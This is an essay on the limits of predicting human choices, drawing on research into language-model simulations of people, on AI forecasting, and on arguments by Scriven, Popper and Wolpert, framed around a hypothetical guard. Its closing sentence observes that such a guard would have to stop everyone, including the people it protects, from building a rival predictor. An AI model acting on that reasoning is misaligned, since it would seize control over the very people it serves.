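In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer a long social survey as that person. The simulated people matched the real ones on about 69% of questions. When the real people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers on about 81%. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants.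 Simulations based only on demographic facts such as age, sex and race scored about 71% on the same scale.

Agreeing with oneself isn't quite the same as the noise ceiling, though. Suppose Bob says "yes" to some question 90% of the time, at random. Two of his answers agree if both are "yes" or both are "no", and the chance of that is

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

But always predicting "yes" is right 90% of the time, so it predicts Bob better than his own previous answer does. If all the survey questions had two options, 81% self-agreement would mean that the highest possible accuracy was between 81% and 90%. It would be 81% if people always gave the same answer to most questions and answered the rest at random, and 90% if they wavered slightly on all of them. In the second case, 69% accuracy is only about 77% of the maximum.

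A ceiling calculated this way also counts every change of mind as noise. If Bob answered differently on Friday because he had lost his job on Wednesday, a predictor with data about the job loss might have predicted the new answer. The ceiling applies only to models limited to what is stable about a person, so a guard that kept watching Bob could in principle exceed it.

Later work has had less success simulating individuals. In 2025 Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models given a person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. This is far below Park's 85% partly because the two studies scored predictions differently. A model can match many survey answers by giving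 the most common response, but the correlation is high only if the model predicts how each person differs from the others.

The average response of a group is easier to predict than one person's choice. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 US survey experiments, which measured things like how much a message changed people's opinions. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and the correlation was just as high for studies that hadn't been published when the model was trained. Predictions like these would help a guard decide which announcement would calm a crowd.

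### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious attempt to predict individual choices is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments involving gambling, memory, learning and many other tasks. About 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices in these experiments. Centaur uses the instructions and everything the person has done so far to estimate the probability of each possible next choice.

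The researchers tested it on people it hadn't seen in training. They scored each model by −ln q, averaged over all choices, where q is the probability it gave to what the person actually did. Centaur scored about 0.44, and the specialized models that psychologists had built for the individual tasks scored about 0.56. Lower is better. To convert these scores into typical probabilities, one calculates

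e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64 and e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57

Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, while the older models gave it 57%. Centaur also kept its advantage when the researchers changed the story used to present a task.

This is a real improvement, and a single model achieved it across many kinds of task. It is hard to determine how close the model comes to the noise ceiling. Someone who is learning as they go never faces exactly the same situation twice, so for many of these experiments nobody can measure how consistently the person would have responded if the situation had been repeated.

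Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur captures how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced a task's instructions with an order to press a particular key, and found that Centaur often still predicted the choices people make under the original instructions. Bowers's criticism hardly matters for Alice, because she needs to forecast Bob's choices correctly, not think like him. Liu and Ding's matters a lot, because an avoider adds a new aim to the usual task, and a model that doesn't account for that aim will predict what he would have done without it.

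Centaur predicts well when it sees each of a person's real choices before predicting the next. But when Sabrina Namazova and colleagues let it play through whole experiments by itself in 2025, its behaviour drifted away from that of people. To predict what Bob will do next month, a guard has to forecast in the second way, since it can't yet see the choices he will make before then.

### Forecasting elections and wars

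Predictions of world events are another test, since elections, wars and treaties depend on what people decide. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think that forecasts of such events have a lot of unavoidable error and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit. Nobody can measure such a noise ceiling with repeated trials, because each election happens only once.

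AI forecasters have been catching up quickly with the best human forecasters. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing comparison called ForecastBench, reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that the models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

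Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup that is open to people and machines. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and according to reports in September 2026, an AI system has now won one of these cups. If the reports are right, the win is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it doesn't settle the matter. A cup has a few dozen questions on mixed subjects, so luck has a large influence on who comes first in a big field. Their prediction was about geopolitics and trained teams with tools, and their word "meaningfully" implies a lead that lasts more than one season. If a machine kept winning by a clear margin, that would show that the human forecasters had not been near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

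Few of the people behind these events are trying to defeat the forecasters. Voters don't change sides to make a Metaculus forecast wrong. A general planning a surprise attack does want to mislead anyone forecasting it, but he worries far more about his enemy's intelligence service than about a public tournament. A good record on such questions therefore suggests that a predictor can combine public information well, but it doesn't show how well the predictor would do against someone feeding it false information.

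### The experiment that nobody has run

No experiment has yet tested people trying to avoid prediction against a predictor with the computing advantage that the standard reply to diagonalization assumes. The penny machines faced determined opponents but had less computing power than they did. The program in the brain duel had better information than any ordinary observer, but it gained little from calculation and revealed its forecast by turning on the light. Centaur has far more computing power, but nobody in its 160 experiments was paid to prove it wrong.

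The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Experimenters would give a large model a long record of one person's choices and seal its forecast of each new choice until the person had made it. The person would earn money for every wrong forecast. The experimenters would then give the model more time to calculate, using the same record, to see whether its accuracy kept rising or levelled off. They could also have a second group choose by tossing coins. The model's accuracy against that group should stay at 50%, and a higher figure would suggest that information about the choices was leaking to it.

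Researchers would need about 2,400 choices from each person to distinguish an accuracy of 52% from luck with the usual 95% confidence. At five seconds a choice, that would take more than three hours. They would also have to decide when to show people their results, because the monkeys changed their habits as soon as those habits began to earn them less juice.

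## Limits that come from neither noise nor chance

If somebody ran that experiment and the model's accuracy levelled off at 80%, noise in people's brains, chaos around them and deliberate coin tosses might not explain all of the missing 20%. A predictor can also go wrong in a world that has none of these. Bob may have information that the predictor lacks, or a large computer of his own. His choice may depend on what the predictor is going to do. Or he may have an idea that the predictor hasn't generated.

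### Facts that only the avoider knows

Even in a world without chance or chaos, Alice could fail to predict which of two doors Bob will use. Over breakfast, Bob's sister tells him which door leads to her car, and he decides to use that one. Alice knows a great deal about him, but she has no microphone in the kitchen and no record of where the car is.

Alice's records, r, fit two histories, one in which the sister says "left" and one in which she says "right". Alice calculates her forecast, F(r), from those records alone, so it is the same in both histories and must be wrong in one of them. A faster machine lets her use a more elaborate F, but any F gives the same answer for the same records. If 70% of the histories that fit her records lead to the left-hand door, Alice can't be right more than 70% of the time.

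More calculation does help if the fact has left traces. Suppose Alice has a copy of the sister's parking ticket, and only the car park on the left issues ticket numbers that begin with 4. The two histories produce different records, and a machine that checks enough connections may detect the difference.

Most secrets also become less useful to Bob as he acts on them. If the car stays in the same place all month, Alice knows where it is after his first trip. A secret of ten yes-or-no answers can cause her at most ten mistakes if she uses the halving method, knows how the answers determine his choices, and can do the calculation. A secret seed lasts much longer because she can't do the calculation. Private facts therefore hinder prediction most when a decision happens only once, and the decisions a guard most needs to foresee often happen only once.

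Scriven doubted that a psychologist's extra knowledge about a person usually helps predict the choices that matter. His examples were whether someone will bluff at poker and how an unknown enemy strategist will deploy his forces. Alice could study a poker player for years and learn how often he bluffs with a weak hand, but she would still need to see his cards to predict whether he will bluff tonight.

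Alice may also not know all of Bob's options. She can be certain that he prefers the left door to the right one and still be wrong about how he will leave, because he knows about a hatch in the floor. She needs information to find the hatch, so a microphone or a floor plan may help her more than a million more processors. Scriven thought that psychologists would generally gain more from knowing what people are able to do than from exact laws about what they will do.

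### An avoider with a machine of his own

Suppose Bob has all of Alice's data and rents a large computer. Wolpert proved that two independent devices can't both be guaranteed to predict each other. His theorem doesn't determine which of them will fail. That depends on how much calculation each can finish, and by when.

Suppose both start at eight, Alice seals her forecast at nine, and Bob chooses at noon, so she has one hour to calculate and he has four. If their machines are equally fast, he can work out her forecast by nine and go through the other door. He doesn't need a faster machine to win because he can keep calculating after she commits to her forecast.

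If his machine is ten times slower, his four hours are worth only 24 minutes on hers. She can follow his whole calculation, including any attempt to copy her own, and still have 36 minutes to spare. His copy of her forecast wouldn't be ready until six in the evening. In general, if Alice calculates for h hours and then has to wait s hours for Bob to choose, the two are evenly matched when her machine is

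1 + s/h

times as fast as his, ignoring the overhead of simulating another machine. With h = 1 and s = 3, she needs a machine more than four times as fast. She can reduce this by sealing her forecast later.

| Speed of Bob's machine | Alice seals her forecast at nine | Alice seals it just before noon |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Alice's | Bob can copy it and do the opposite | Neither can follow the other's whole calculation |
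| A quarter of Alice's | Neither can follow the other's whole calculation | Alice can follow Bob's reasoning |
| A tenth of Alice's | Alice can follow Bob's reasoning | Alice can follow Bob's reasoning |

When neither can follow the other, Alice has to guess or rely on Bob's habits. A guard also may not be able to wait until just before noon to decide. If its sentry needs three hours to reach the gate, the guard has to commit by nine, and even an avoider with a somewhat slower machine could then outguess it.

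Even an accurate copy is no use to Bob if it comes too late. The blog post *Laplace's Demon* (2014) similarly argues that if Laplace's all-knowing intellect needs more than a day to forecast tomorrow, people won't get the forecast in time to defy it.

Bob could close a tenfold gap by renting ten machines if the calculation can be split between them, which it can't be if each step depends on the result of the one before. A millionfold gap would take a million machines, and Alice would probably notice somebody renting them, or might even own them herself. If she controls what runs on Bob's machine, she can read his calculation while it is running, and Wolpert's theorem doesn't apply because it covers only devices that people can set up independently.

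Bob has better uses for a slow machine than copying Alice's forecast. His phone can stretch a secret seed into thousands of choices, or search his past choices for the kinds of habit that Shannon's machine exploited. Both help him even if Alice has a million times his computing power, but both are ways of randomizing. Copying her forecast works only while the gap in computing power is small, and Alice can widen it again with a faster machine.

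### When the predictor has to forecast itself

Scriven pointed out that people can falsify predictions even about lifeless objects. If astronomers forecast that a comet will return on a certain date, someone may destroy it first. If Alice owns the only rocket that can reach the comet, she has to forecast her own decision in order to forecast where the comet will be.

A guard faces this problem whenever people base their plans on what they expect it to do. A burglar choosing between two towns wants to know where the guard will be next month. If the guard doesn't know that, it may not be able to predict which town the burglar will choose. The more influence the guard has, the more of other people's choices depend on its own.

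Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor can forecast a person who has found out about it. As Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, the person's behaviour then depends on the predictor's, so the two effectively form one system and the predictor has to predict itself. Popper thought this impossible for two reasons, one physical and one based on Gödel's theorem. He concluded that the universe isn't deterministic, even if Newton's physics is correct.

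MacKay, who had called free choices logically indeterminate in a 1960 paper, reached a related conclusion about people forecasting themselves. In a 1967 lecture he imagined a person whose brain is as mechanical as clockwork and a computer that has all the facts about how that brain works. In Takács's adaptation, a man called Peter uses such a computer on himself. From the state of his brain, S, and the laws of nature, L, the computer calculates that he will make decision P, and Peter reads this on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain to a new state, S′, which includes his knowledge of P. The correct forecast is now whatever L and S′ imply, which Takács calls P′. If Peter works out P′ and reads that, his brain changes again.

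Takács's argument doesn't show that Peter can never predict with certainty what he will do, because P′ may be the same decision as P. If Lloyd had read on a monitor that he was about to order half a plate of chile rellenos, his brain would have changed a little, but he might well have ordered it anyway. Alice doesn't want to defy her own forecasts, so forecasting herself needn't produce the contradiction that Syrakos found in the demon's two-button task.

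She does face a problem of efficiency, because Lloyd's theorem about deciders also covers a decider that tries to forecast itself. As he puts it, "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." He imagines asking a computer's operating system how it will share out memory between programs, which it would have to run its algorithms to answer.

More computing power doesn't remove this difficulty. If Alice gets a machine a thousand times as fast and uses it to do a thousand times as much thinking about where to post her sentry, a full simulation of that thinking also takes a thousand times as much computation. Lloyd's proof allows for shortcuts in particular cases, so she may predict her easy decisions, as his wife predicted what he would have for lunch. But if she simulates tomorrow's deliberation in full today, she has made the decision a day early, and she may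 have to make it again if there is news overnight.

### Committing to a policy

Alice may be able to avoid predicting her own future deliberation by deciding early. She can choose a rule for what she will do in each situation, commit to it, and then forecast how people will behave given that rule. The rule replaces the deliberation she would otherwise have to predict.

Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that a prediction about one's own future can't take account of the effect of learning it. He says adaptive control theory refutes this, particularly Bellman's equations, which engineers use to plan a series of decisions. The planner starts with the last decision, works out the best choice in each situation that could arise, and then moves back one step at a time. At each step, the planner already knows how it will act later.

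Suppose Alice has a floodlight with enough battery for one night, and the light is certain to keep Bob out while it is on. There is a 30% chance that he will come tonight and a 60% chance that he will come tomorrow. If she still has the battery tomorrow, she should use it. If she uses it tonight, she can expect an average of 0.6 burglaries, all tomorrow. If she saves it, she can expect 0.3, so she should save it.

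Now suppose Bob can see the gate from his window, and a light tonight would reduce the chance of his coming tomorrow from 60% to 20%. If Alice uses the battery tonight, she can expect an average of 0.2 burglaries, compared with 0.3 if she saves it, so she should use it. She has forecast her own action and Bob's reaction to it without simulating herself thinking about the problem tomorrow.

This is a good reply to Popper, but a policy works only if it is simple enough to evaluate in advance. If Alice's rule is "Do whatever I calculate to be best on the day", she can't forecast its results without doing the calculation she was trying to avoid. But Bob can probably work out a simple rule too. If the rule is to guard the north gate on weekdays, he will come on a weekday and use the south gate. Alice can prevent this by building coin tosses into the rule, like the sentry who stands at the north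 gate 75% of the time.

Alice also has to keep to her rule. Suppose a reliable neighbour phones to say that Bob is at the south gate, and the rule sends the sentry north. If Alice follows the rule, she loses what is behind the south gate. If she breaks it, people will learn that she doesn't always follow it, and forecasts that relied on it will fail. She could have included phone calls from neighbours in the rule, but she can't write instructions for events she hasn't imagined. Committing to a rule removes much of the self-prediction problem without better sensors or a faster machine, but it makes her less able to respond to surprises.

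### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Popper had another argument, which he aimed at people who claimed to know where history was heading. Mises Wire sets out its steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The article notes that most of the argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. The usual reason for accepting this claim is that predicting a discovery in full detail requires making it. Someone who wrote down the equations of relativity in 1800, as a forecast of what physicists would one day believe, would already have discovered relativity.

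According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper claimed that it is impossible to predict the growth of knowledge completely "from within the world". This seems right about a society that is trying to predict its own discoveries. But a predictor inside the world can already know things that the people it is predicting have yet to discover. A mathematics teacher can predict that a pupil will find a proof before the end of the lesson, because the teacher already knows the proof and has to predict only when the pupil will find it.

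Alice is in the teacher's position if she already has the idea that Bob is about to reach. Suppose she knows that the lock on the south gate opens if somebody lifts the handle while turning it. A hundred burglars are interested in the gate, and each has a 1% chance per month of working this out independently. The chance that at least one of them does so in the first month is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and within a year it is almost certain. She may not know which burglar it will be, but that is because of private facts or noise in their brains. Popper's argument doesn't prevent her from making either forecast.

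More computing power could put Alice in this position more often, because she could search through possible tricks, proofs and plans before people found them. It helps less with discoveries that depend on observation. Nobody can calculate from existing records what is in an unexplored cave, and if Bob is the first to go in, he learns something that only he knows. Alice also can't be sure that she has found every idea she could have worked out. For example, her list of Bob's options may include every door, window and hatch in the building, and he may then think of having himself delivered in a crate.

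A defender who thinks of a new weakness may reveal it by fixing it. Replacing the lock on the south gate protects that gate, but it also shows a hundred burglars that the old lock had a flaw, and other gates may have the same lock. A guard that bans an ingredient because it has thought of a new weapon has the same problem on a larger scale. It may have to choose between leaving the idea for someone to find and drawing attention to it.

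Popper's argument does apply to Alice's own future ideas. She can't use an idea today that she won't have until next year. A faster machine might let her have it this year, but there would still be later ideas she hadn't reached. This affects her forecasts of other people only if those ideas influence them, for example through something she publishes or a change in how she guards the gates. She can prevent that by committing to ignore new ideas for a year. This would make her forecasts safer, but she couldn't use anything she thought of that year to guard the gates better.

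### Enough sensors and a lasting lead

Someone who thinks that only noise, randomization and chaos limit a powerful predictor can reply that private facts and borrowed machines are obstacles only because of the equipment the predictor happens to have. With a microphone in the kitchen, Alice would know which door leads to the car. If her machine were far ahead of everyone else's, it wouldn't matter how many computers Bob rented. The claim was about limits a predictor could never overcome, and Alice could overcome both of these without any change in the laws of physics.

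That is a fair defence for those two limits, though the equipment would have to be extremely good. Suppose Alice's sensors pick up 99% of the relevant facts, and one of Bob's choices depends on 20 of them. If the gaps are independent, she has all 20 only about 82% of the time, since 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. The gaps probably wouldn't be independent, because people who knew about the sensors would look for places without them. If Bob spent even a minute in such a place reading a note, Alice's sensors would miss what it said.

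Sensors would also help the predictor against some coin tosses. Once a coin has landed, the result is a private fact, and a camera could reveal it before Alice has to commit to a choice. The difference between hiding a fact and choosing at random therefore depends partly on timing.

Alice's lead in computing power also has to last. Scriven thought that anyone who claims human choices are completely predictable must also claim that there are facts about people that nobody can convey to them, and he considered the second claim false. A large compute gap makes that claim more plausible, but Alice would have to keep the gap over everyone who might want to defy her, however much their machines improved.

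Scriven applied the same reasoning to God, who could foresee our choices only by keeping us from knowing what he knows or by making us unable to defy him. He added that, under certain conditions, his theorem allows only one all-knowing god. Similarly, two guards with equal computing power and the same data couldn't both be reliable predictors if each wanted to surprise the other. To keep its lead, the first guard would have to stop everyone, including the people it was there to protect, from building the second.
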